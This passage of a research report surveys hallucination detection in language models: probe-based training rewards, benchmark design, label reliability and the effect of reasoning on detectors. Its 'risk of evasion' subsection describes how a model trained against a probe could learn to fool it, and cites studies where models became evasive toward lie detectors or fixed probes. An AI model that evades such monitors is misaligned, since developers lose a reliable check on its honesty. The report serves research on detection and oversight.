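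Their system uses four probes. One finds factual claims as the model writes, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt in which it can keep, withdraw or correct it. The last two probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores feed into the reward. The probes learned from examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled using web search.

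The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of the gain came from the corrections rather than from a more accurate model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| The model makes fewer false claims after a correction appears in its text | 35 |
| The corrections and withdrawals themselves, minus any new errors | 13 |

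The reduction was roughly 30% when the untrained model used the same hallucination probes and inserted its own corrections into the text. To reach the 58% reduction, the model also had to write 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim, and the reward probes helped pick the best one.

At the chosen threshold, the probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations the trained model still produced, and 85% of their flags were right. The model fixed 22% of the caught hallucinations and properly withdrew another 36%, so the system found and dealt with about a third of all the trained model's hallucinations.

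*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, puts the cost per correction at about one ninetieth of a judge model's. The researchers spent $3,818 on computing rewards over the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The comparison covers only the scoring during those steps, not the labels Gemini had already supplied for training the probes.

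### The risk of evasion

Training a model to satisfy a detector may teach it to evade the detector. The model could learn to represent false claims so that the probe classifies them as true, or it could produce false statements that happen to score well. Either way, the score would improve while the hallucinations continued, and the detector would no longer work for developers.

Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy read the corrections written by the model being trained, and the probes scored the copy's activations. The model being trained could therefore increase its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations.

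They then ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used the scores to choose among its corrections. The success rates were almost the same as when the probes ran on the frozen copy's activations, so training had not made them useless. This test used a single training run.

The trained model also doesn't seem to have learned to write text that merely fools the probes. Gemini, not the probes, counted the final hallucinations, although it may have repeated some of its errors from the training labels. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, 63.4 per answer against 63.6, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

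The training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might produce evasion. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models that became either honest or evasive, depending on how accurate the detector was and how close training kept the model to its starting point. Their detector also read the original model's activations, so using a frozen copy does not rule out evasion. But they deliberately rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, while Goodfire's reward had no such incentive.

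*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) adjusted a model's activations directly to satisfy a probe, the route Goodfire blocked. Models quickly evaded a fixed probe, but when the researchers kept updating the probe during training, behavior improved and a new probe could still detect the unwanted trait.

A probe can also become less reliable when nobody trains against it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model to solve logic puzzles, using a reward that led it, in ten runs, to claim proofs that did not exist. A probe they had fitted before this training still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its old threshold it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles that had no proof. Developers therefore have to recheck the threshold after updating a model, even if the probe still ranks well.

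Sometimes the ranking gets worse too. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model trained on coding tasks. When the probe was refitted at each stage, the score fell only to 0.792.

### What each method needs

Reading activations requires the model's weights, which customers of a closed model such as GPT-6 don't have. They see only the text and, in some cases, token probabilities.

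| Method | What it needs | Extra work for each answer | Works with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model | Almost none | Only if the provider returns them |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short question | Yes |
| Semantic entropy, discrete version | Text | About ten more answers, plus sorting | Yes |
| Probe on the model itself | The model's weights | Almost none | Only for the provider |
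| Probe on a second model | Text, and the weights of an open model | One reading by the second model | Yes |
| Training with a probe as reward | The model's weights and a training run | None for the trained model alone; up to 32 corrections per flag in the full system | Only for the provider |

If a model's weights are unavailable, a probe can run on a second model that reads the first model's answers. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when it judged another model's answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the same approach, with an open "observer" model reading answers from other models, two of them closed. Changing the observer requires training a new probe.

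Developers can already build the first three methods around a commercial model, but the probes and the training method are still research. Obeso and colleagues have released their code and data, but they say their probes are not reliable enough for production. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B answered SimpleQA questions and stopped with "I don't know" as soon as any token's probe score crossed a threshold. Its remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. Goodfire has demonstrated its training method on one model with 12 billion parameters and calls the result a first data point.

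## How accurate are detectors when tested?

A detector's score depends on the test as well as the detector. One fine-tuned model found 99% of the hallucinations in one benchmark but misjudged more than a quarter of the answers in another. To build a benchmark, researchers collect answers, label each as sound or hallucinated, and choose a metric that compares the labels with the detector's output. Each of these choices can raise or lower the score.

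### Natural and planted errors

In practice, a detector has to find errors that arise naturally, but these can be rare and expensive to collect. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark about reviews of scientific papers, two experts checked 1,161 real reviews against the papers and found only 20 hallucinations. Many researchers therefore plant errors, either by altering true text or by asking a model to write something false, so that they already know where each error is.

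Planted errors can be much easier to detect than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, as a detector. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). The detector scored 0.996 on HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 wrote false answers on request. It scored only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on their own TRIVIA+, which both contain natural errors.

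Some of this gap comes from the base rate. A program that flagged everything would score 0.67 on HaluEval, where half the answers are hallucinations, and 0.52 on TRIVIA+, where 35% are. But that can't explain a near-perfect score on one set and a mediocre one on the other. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by similarity, HaluEval's false answers were separate from the true ones, while natural errors were mixed in with true answers. The detector probably learned to recognize how a model writes when told to write something false.

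| Test set | Where the errors come from | Who labels them | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (question answering) | A model told to write false answers | Nobody; the errors are planted | Whether a detector recognizes errors written on request |
| RAGTruth | Natural answers by six models | People, who mark the words | Whether it finds claims the source doesn't support |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural answers by three models | Up to six people per answer | The same, with long sources |
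| TriviaQA, NQ-Open, HotpotQA | The tested model's own answers | Usually software, using a reference answer | Whether it finds factual errors, including those of new models |
| HALUREAL | True passages with altered facts | Nobody; the errors are planted | Whether it can find and correct particular false words |
| HALUFAKE | Descriptions of things that don't exist | Nobody; every item is false | Whether it recognizes invention, but not how often it raises false alarms |

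### How reliable the labels are

Researchers often measure agreement between two labelers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the share of answers on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. Two studies of short factual answers, both described below, report kappas of 0.80 and 0.81.

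Long sources are harder to label. The 18 trained annotators who labeled TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. People also disagree about exactly which words are wrong. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) compared each annotator of the Mu-SHROOM dataset with the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 when scored by the characters they marked and 0.29 when phrases had to have identical boundaries. A detector that marks phrases can therefore lose points over boundaries that people don't agree on either.

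Hiring people to label every new model's answers is slow, so many researchers use software that compares each answer with a reference answer. A popular measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appear in both answers in the same order. If the series has L words, the model's answer has m and the reference has n, the score is 2L/(m + n). Researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

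This rule can mislabel both correct and false answers. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "12 May 1821", the false answer "12 May 1812" scores 4/6, or 0.67, and counts as sound.

### Better labels, lower scores

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much such labels had inflated detectors' scores. Three people first judged 200 answers, many of them chosen because ROUGE-L and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labeled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The difference would probably be smaller in a random sample.

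The researchers then scored the same detectors against both kinds of label. The table gives average AUROC on three sets of factual questions. EigenScore and eRank both measure how the model's activations vary.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap → model's labels | Mistral-7B, word overlap → model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.74 → 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.78 → 0.71 |
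| EigenScore | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.66 |
| eRank | 0.77 → 0.64 | 0.77 → 0.61 |

The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. With Llama, some detectors' scores barely changed or even improved. The better labels also moved semantic entropy to first place among the four detectors with both models.

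Answer length explains much of the inflation. Long answers get low ROUGE-L scores even when they are right, so a detector that tends to flag long answers agrees with the faulty labels. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, without changing any facts, raised measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length is also a real but crude sign of error, because wrong answers tended to be longer under the better labels too. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral. That came close to semantic entropy (0.73) and beat perplexity (0.64) and EigenScore (0.69), and there is little reason to use a complex detector that does no better than length.

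Labeling answers with a language model instead of word overlap can still produce unreliable labels, because they depend on the model's instructions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with a person's labels for 900 answers, 499 of them sound. When they told GPT-5.4 to check whether the reference supported the answer, it labeled 381 of the sound answers as hallucinations. When they told it to count only contradictions and false details, the number fell to 76. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, mislabeling 84 sound answers under the first instruction and 54 under the second.

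The first instruction tests for unfaithful answers and the second for factual errors. A reference answer is often a single name, so it doesn't support any true details that a model adds. For the same reason, an entailment classifier at its usual threshold wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers.

Labels from a language model can also favor detectors built on language models. In Chen and colleagues' tests on TRIVIA+, one such detector had an F1 of 0.93 against labels from a language model given much the same instructions as the detector, and 0.69 against human labels.

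### HALUREAL and HALUFAKE

Planted errors avoid most of these labeling problems and allow a harder test, in which the detector must find the false words and correct them. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave this test to 14 language models from the Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek, HY3, Llama and Qwen3 families.

To make HALUREAL, they took true passages from Wikipedia and answers from existing question sets, in English and Chinese, and had three large open models introduce errors of three kinds:

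- Misattribution gives one person, place or organization a fact that belongs to another.
- Numerical deviation changes a number or date.
- Detail invention adds something plausible that doesn't exist.

The alterations ranged from obvious, such as changing an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 to a Norwegian one formed in 1985, to subtle, such as changing a song's run from 29 weeks to 28. All three models had to approve each altered passage, and people who checked a sample found about 98% of its alterations valid.

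The detectors judged the passages without consulting outside sources, and could answer "uncertain" for half a point. Half the passages were accurate, so guessing would score about 50%. The table shows English-language results for seven of the models. The fourth column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy, with half credit | Answered "uncertain" | Right when it gave a verdict | Finding the false words (F1) | Located errors it corrected |
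|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% | 0.73 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% | 0.60 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74% | 0.47 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% | 0.43 | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% | 0.43 | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5% | 15.6% | 66% | 0.25 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 54% | 0.25 | 15% |

Models were much better at judging a passage than at finding what was wrong with it. GPT-5.4 had higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 mini was right more often when it gave a verdict, perhaps because it gave one only on easier passages. The scoring gives little reward for such caution, because a blind guess between the two possible verdicts earns half a point on average, the same as "uncertain".

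Moderate errors were the hardest to detect. On average, the models recognized 88% of passages with obvious errors, 82% with subtle ones and 77% with moderate ones. Subtle errors may have been easier to detect than moderate ones because some of the subtle passages contained an invented detail as well as altered facts.

For each language, HALUFAKE has 500 encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist, such as lunar ceremonies in a "Kingdom of Virell". On the English set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 53.4%, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5 mini. Gemini's score was low because it answered "uncertain" for 93.2% of the descriptions, which earned half credit. It flagged the other 6.8% and accepted none as sound. A model that flagged everything would score 100%, since the set contains no true descriptions. Qwen3-8B scored 95.9% but was close to guessing on HALUREAL, so it may flag too much.

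Giving five Qwen3 models web search results improved their ability to detect, locate and correct errors on HALUREAL, and made them answer "uncertain" less often. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, but even with search they could still lag behind the best models without it, partly because they made poor use of incomplete or irrelevant results.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 5,000 examples also helped on new passages of the same kind. On outside benchmarks, the fine-tuned models improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on records of agents using tools. As with HaluEval, some of what they learned was probably specific to the planted errors.

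Models seem to rank in much the same order on HALUREAL as on natural errors. Across the 14 models, accuracy on HALUREAL had a correlation with accuracy on a separate set of natural errors of 0.95 for English and 0.87 for Chinese. A high correlation doesn't mean the scores themselves are similar, so a model that scores 85% on HALUREAL could still score much lower on natural errors.

### Differences between tasks, languages and lengths

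In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Every detector was tested with the same prompts, answers and labels, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. The table gives AUROC for four of the detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The probe, SAPLMA, was trained on labeled answers from each dataset, while the other three needed no training.

| Task | Stated confidence | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Probe |
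|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (eight sets) | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Answers based on documents | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Tool calls | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

No detector exceeded 0.70 on summaries for any of the four models tested. Semantic entropy did much worse here than in *The Illusion of Progress*, although both studies used Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the difference.

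Results also vary with the model that wrote the answers. SEP, a probe that estimates semantic entropy from a single answer, had an AUROC of 0.83 on Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics answers but only 0.58 on Qwen3-8B's.

The effect of language is harder to isolate. On HALUREAL, Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as accurate in Chinese as in English (84.4% against 84.9%), while GPT-5.4 fell from 71.3% in English to 63.1% in Chinese. But the Chinese passages aren't translations of the English ones, so differences in subject may also affect the scores.

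Every detector that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+ did worse on long sources. The F1 score of their fine-tuned detector fell from 0.73 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.50 on sources over 5,000. The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had only written instructions, fell less, from 0.71 to 0.62.

### Moving a detector to new material

A developer may not have labeled examples from the subject in which a detector will be used. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested detectors on subjects they had not been trained on. For each of five small models, they trained one detector on each of six subjects, including general knowledge, law, finance and science, and tested it on all six. The detectors used the activity of individual neurons, the smallest computing units in the network. Average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the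 others, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

This probably overstates the problem for factual questions. In the finance test, models classified the sentiment of a phrase, and in the code test, they judged whether a program had a security flaw. Wrong labels counted as hallucinations, though mislabeling something is very different from inventing a fact such as a person's birthday.

Scores fall less when a detector moves between sets of similar questions. In *TriLens* (2026), a detector that reads the model's uncertainty at each layer fell from 0.907 to 0.848 when it moved between four benchmarks, and SAPLMA fell from 0.778 to 0.678. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) found that two methods lost at most 0.01 across six sources, while a third, Lookback Lens, lost 0.15 and fell to chance. The methods that lost more had used one source to choose which parts of the network to read.

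A change of task can affect accuracy even when the subject is similar. *Grounding Probes* trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, although RAGTruth contains summaries too.

Obeso and colleagues found that a probe can judge another model's answers with little loss in performance if it still reads the activations of the model it was trained on. *CHORD* (2026) applied three types of detector directly to a different model's activations, and their performance fell almost to the level of guessing. The same position in two models' lists of activations can represent different things, even if the lists are equally long.

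### Errors by stronger models

Many of the labeled errors used to test detectors come from old models. Those in RAGTruth come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which make many mistakes that current models avoid. Researchers have fewer errors to study in stronger models. For example, *OptArgus* (2026), which tests detectors on mathematical models of planning problems, left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they would have made too few natural errors on its tasks.

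The errors that remain may also be harder to detect, as *HalDec-Bench* (2026) found with image captions. Gemini 3 made errors in 6.5% of its sentences, compared with 26.5% for ShareGPT, an older captioning system. The errors of Gemini 3 and GPT-5 tended to be subtle, and detectors, including commercial models, had more trouble with them. Text may follow the same pattern. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that models differ in the share of their errors that they repeat confidently, and these errors are hard to detect. High scores on the errors of 2023 models are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a model released in late 2026.

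### Which results can be compared

The same detector output can get different scores if benchmarks mark different units of text. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, one prediction scored from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marked characters, words, names or whole sentences.

F1 also depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to science questions were hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions. Thresholds chosen on subjects where hallucinations were common gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other subjects where they were common, but 0.06 on commonsense questions.

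In the table below, only results with the same letter can be compared, because they share a test set, labels and a metric. The two results in group F show how readily each model flagged an invention, not which is the better detector. Group G compares one method on familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

| Group | Method | Test set | Metric | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Semantic entropy | Mistral-7B's answers, three question sets | AUROC | 0.73 | *The Illusion of Progress* |
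| A | Average answer length | Same | AUROC | 0.71 | Same |
| A | Perplexity | Same | AUROC | 0.64 | Same |
| B | Probe (SAPLMA) | Llama-3.1-8B's answers, eight question sets | AUROC | 0.81 | Li and colleagues |
| B | Perplexity | Same | AUROC | 0.76 | Same |
| B | Semantic entropy | Same | AUROC | 0.63 | Same |
| C | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | HaluEval | F1 | 0.996 | Chen and colleagues |
| C | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions | HaluEval | F1 | 0.825 | Same |
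| D | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | TRIVIA+ | F1 | 0.663 | Same |
| D | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions | TRIVIA+ | F1 | 0.694 | Same |
| E | Gemini 3.1 Pro | HALUREAL, English | Accuracy, with half credit | 84.9% | Qiu and colleagues |
| E | GPT-5.4 | HALUREAL, English | Accuracy, with half credit | 71.3% | Same |
| F | Gemini 3.1 Pro | HALUFAKE, English | Recall, with half credit | 53.4% | Same |
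| F | GPT-5 mini | HALUFAKE, English | Recall, with half credit | 96.7% | Same |
| G | Neuron-based detector, same subject as in training | Six subjects, five models | AUROC | 0.783 | Vaddi and Vaddi |
| G | Neuron-based detector, different subject | Same | AUROC | 0.563 | Same |

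## Does reasoning help or hinder detection?

When a language model is used as a detector, reasoning before it gives a verdict usually makes the verdict more accurate, but often makes its scores less useful when only a few false alarms are acceptable. When the model being checked reasons before answering, its token probabilities are less useful for detecting hallucinations, but in some tests disagreement between its repeated answers is more useful.

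### Lynx with and without its reasoning

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, ran ten language models as detectors, with reasoning on and off. The researchers, most of them at Apple, gave each model a question, a source and an answer. The model had to output PASS if the source supported the answer and FAIL if it didn't. They turned reasoning off in different ways, depending on the model:

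- Five general models (Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion) reasoned only when the prompt asked for it.
- Three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) reason by default, so the researchers put an empty trace at the start of the reply.
- The two sizes of Lynx, the detector trained to write its reasons before its verdict, received a prompt that asked for the verdict alone. This departs from Lynx's training, which may have cost it some accuracy.

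To get a score from each model, the researchers wrote the opening of the verdict themselves and read the probabilities the model gave to PASS and FAIL as the next token. The score is P(FAIL) / (P(PASS) + P(FAIL)), so a model that gives FAIL 0.72 and PASS 0.18 scores the answer 0.8. With reasoning on, they took this reading after the model had finished its trace.

The table gives results on HaluBench, a collection of six test sets from the developers of Lynx. The accuracy figures use a threshold of 0.5, and the recall figures use whichever threshold gives the stated false positive rate.

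| Measure | Lynx-8B, off → on | Lynx-70B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.9% → 83.0% | 76.4% → 86.5% |
| AUROC | 0.84 → 0.88 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 46.5% → 35.4% | 56.0% → 52.7% |
| Recall at 3% | 53.8% → 53.0% | 64.4% → 63.2% |
| Recall at 5% | 59.0% → 60.5% | 69.1% → 68.5% |
| Recall at 15% | 71.6% → 77.9% | 81.9% → 81.1% |

Reasoning raised Lynx-8B's accuracy by 11 points, but it lowered the share of hallucinations the model caught by 11 points when the false positive rate was held at 1%. The two modes caught equal shares at a false positive rate between 3% and 5%. At the default threshold, where its accuracy was 83%, Lynx-8B wrongly flagged 17.3% of the sound answers.

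Much of the gain in accuracy may simply reflect where the default threshold falls. Lynx-70B ranked answers about equally well in both modes, as its AUROC shows, yet its accuracy differed by 10 points. A developer who picked a better threshold could probably recover much of that difference with reasoning off. (The 70B averages contain a small oddity: most of the figures for one set, FinanceBench, are identical to those for the 8B model, which looks like a copying error.)

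### Why confident mistakes are costly

Chegini and colleagues attributed the lost recall to overconfidence. They cut a reasoning trace off after each token and read the verdict probabilities at that point. In one case from their parallel tests on unsafe content, a detector gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its trace and 99% at the end. Averaged over many false alarms, including ones about hallucinations, the probability of the wrong verdict rose steadily as the trace grew.

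This can lower recall while accuracy rises, as in an invented example where a detector is allowed to flag at most 10 of 1,000 sound answers. With reasoning off, 150 of them score above 0.5, but only 10 score above 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 meets the limit, and the detector catches every hallucination that scores higher than that. With reasoning on, only 80 sound answers score above 0.5, but 40 of those score above 0.99. The threshold has to go above 0.99, and the detector misses every hallucination that scores below it.

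In the safety tests, most scores with reasoning on were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for wrong verdicts, while more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7 with reasoning off. This is probably because a finished reasoning trace usually contains a conclusion already, and the verdict only repeats it. The verdict's probability then reflects how clearly the trace reached that conclusion, which is little evidence of whether the conclusion is right.

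The averaged curves are weaker evidence than they look because they cover only cases that ended as false alarms, where the final probability is above 0.5 by definition. But this selection doesn't explain why the final probability came so close to 1.

### Where reasoning helped even at 1%

The average for HaluBench hides large differences between its six sets. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate.

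| Set | Content | Lynx-8B, off → on | QwQ-32B, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | General questions, with errors a model wrote on request | 55.6% → 43.5% | 66.2% → 45.9% |
| RAGTruth | Natural answers based on documents | 30.6% → 6.9% | 14.4% → 10.6% |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 4.0% → 3.0% | 7.0% → 6.4% |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research | 28.0% → 20.6% | 54.0% → 23.6% |
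| CovidQA | COVID-19 | 68.8% → 57.4% | 26.6% → 70.6% |
| FinanceBench | Company finances | 7.8% → 5.0% | 10.2% → 15.8% |
| Average, weighted by size | | 46.5% → 35.4% | 51.8% → 39.2% |

On CovidQA, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's low number of false alarms on that dataset. At the default threshold with reasoning on, QwQ-32B flagged 2.4% of the sound answers in CovidQA, compared with 27.6% in PubMedQA. Because there were so few confident mistakes to exclude, the threshold could stay low enough to catch most hallucinations. The other two reasoning models and the two largest Qwen2.5 models also did better on CovidQA with reasoning on.

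HaluEval makes up about two-thirds of HaluBench, so it dominates the average. If all six sets counted equally, QwQ-32B's loss from reasoning would shrink from about 13 points to 1, and the DeepSeek model's would disappear. Lynx-8B would still lose about 10 points. For the reasoning models, the case against reasoning therefore depends heavily on HaluEval, whose planted errors differ from natural ones. The paper's title changed from reasoning "can hurt" recall in 2025 to "hurts" in the version that Chegini and colleagues published in March 2026, but the earlier wording fits these results better.

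Most of the sets contain about 500 answers without hallucinations, so a 1% false positive rate allows only about five false alarms. A few overconfident verdicts can therefore move the threshold a lot, which makes the results for individual sets less certain than their decimal places suggest. On DROP and FinanceBench, each detector found less than a sixth of the hallucinations at this false positive rate in both modes.

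### Averaging the two modes

A developer can combine both modes by averaging their scores. If a sound answer scores 0.99 with reasoning on and 0.3 with it off, its average is about 0.65, while a hallucination that scores high in both modes keeps a high average. On CovidQA, averaging gave QwQ-32B a recall of 79.2%, better than either mode alone. Adding the run with reasoning off takes little extra computation because it needs only one more reading of the source and a single token of output.

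Averaging was less successful in the safety tests. For two of the five general models, it found slightly less unsafe content at a 1% false positive rate than the mode without reasoning did.

Chegini and colleagues also tried, only on safety tasks, telling the detector to flag content only if it was highly certain, for example at least 90%. With reasoning on, this instruction raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, from 21.5% to 40.1%, but turning reasoning off generally still worked better.

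A detector that stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 did worse than one scored by the probability it assigned to its verdict. Chegini and colleagues report this comparison only for QwQ-32B on nine safety sets. The table gives average recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

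Stated confidence had a recall of zero on five of the nine sets with reasoning off and on four with it on. The two scores ranked messages in a similar order, so the problem seems to be that a model outputs only a few different numbers. If 5% of the harmless messages all get a confidence of 95, no threshold can flag just 1% of them. Reasoning improved stated confidence, but it still did slightly worse than the weaker of the two probability scores. Developers who use GPT-6 models as detectors may have no better option, because those models return token probabilities only when reasoning is off.

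The researchers acknowledge that they tested a limited range of models and benchmarks and kept the prompts, decoding settings and input length fixed. They call for tests of other kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning with tools. None of their detectors was as capable as the best models of late 2026, which may make fewer confident mistakes.

### Why HALUREAL and HALUFAKE favor reasoning

Qiu and colleagues tested five Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and found more benefit from reasoning. On HALUREAL, which mixes true passages with altered ones and supplies no source, reasoning helped the models find and correct the false words. One altered passage linked Samsung's television service to webOS. With reasoning on, a model identified webOS as LG's operating system and Tizen as Samsung's. In another case, reasoning stopped a model from flagging a correct description of a 2014 crime film.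 Web search generally helped more than reasoning did.

On HALUFAKE, the set of descriptions of invented things, reasoning raised recall and made the models answer "uncertain" less often. Both changes would follow if reasoning made the models give definite answers more often. Suppose a model flags 20 of 100 descriptions and answers "uncertain" for the other 80. With half credit for "uncertain", its recall is 60%. With reasoning on, it flags 30 of those 80, accepts 10 as true and remains uncertain about 40. Recall rises to 70%, even though the model now wrongly accepts 10 descriptions. The test also can't show whether reasoning causes more false alarms, because every description is of something invented.

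The choice of metric explains much of the apparent conflict with *Reasoning's Razor*. Both studies found that reasoning improved performance when the detector gave only a verdict. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning hurt performance only when they limited false alarms to a few percent. Qiu and colleagues couldn't apply such a limit because they collected verdicts without scores. The same Qwen3 models might also lose recall at a 1% false positive rate, but no one has tested this on HALUREAL.

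The tasks also differ. A HaluBench detector is given the source and needs to compare two texts. On HALUREAL, it has to recall the facts itself, and a reasoning trace gives it room to do so, for example to recall that Samsung uses Tizen. The choice of metric also cannot explain why reasoning helped QwQ-32B on CovidQA but hurt it on PubMedQA, because both results use the same metric.

### Impossible statistics

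A model may also fail to use a check that it can perform. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, an analyst estimates from 2,400 customer accounts that a company keeps 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual margin of error for such an estimate is

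1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.03 points would require about 8 million accounts.

When asked to review this claim by itself, the models identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of cases. Most also caught an implausibly high correlation in a public-health claim, but the models rarely spotted a marketing result reported as more statistically significant than its experiment could have shown. They also criticized every valid claim, so they would have made poor detectors even on this task.

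In the chat, the models had to estimate the true figure from all four sources. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The score is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst. When no one else agreed with the analyst, Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.58 and 0.48, so it discounted the impossible statistics a little.

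Reasoning rarely corrected this. On the customer question, Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 15% of its traces and still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned it in 29% and endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one trace, Sonnet called the interval suspicious, then decided to give the analyst significant weight and gave an estimate close to the analyst's. The failure also appeared with reasoning off, so reasoning didn't cause it.

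Telling models to check the statistics had mixed effects. Pradhan and Goley conclude that this only made models more skeptical in general, because those that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging. When GPT-5.4 was given a checklist of the exact flaws to look for, its score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. But the checklist is unrealistic, because a user would have to know the flaw in advance.

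This experiment measures how models weigh sources and uses no flags or thresholds, so a different metric wouldn't reconcile its results with HALUREAL's. It suggests that a detector should be given one narrow question, such as whether a particular interval is possible. A detector asked to judge a whole document may never make that check, however long it reasons.

### Errors in answers that a model reasoned out

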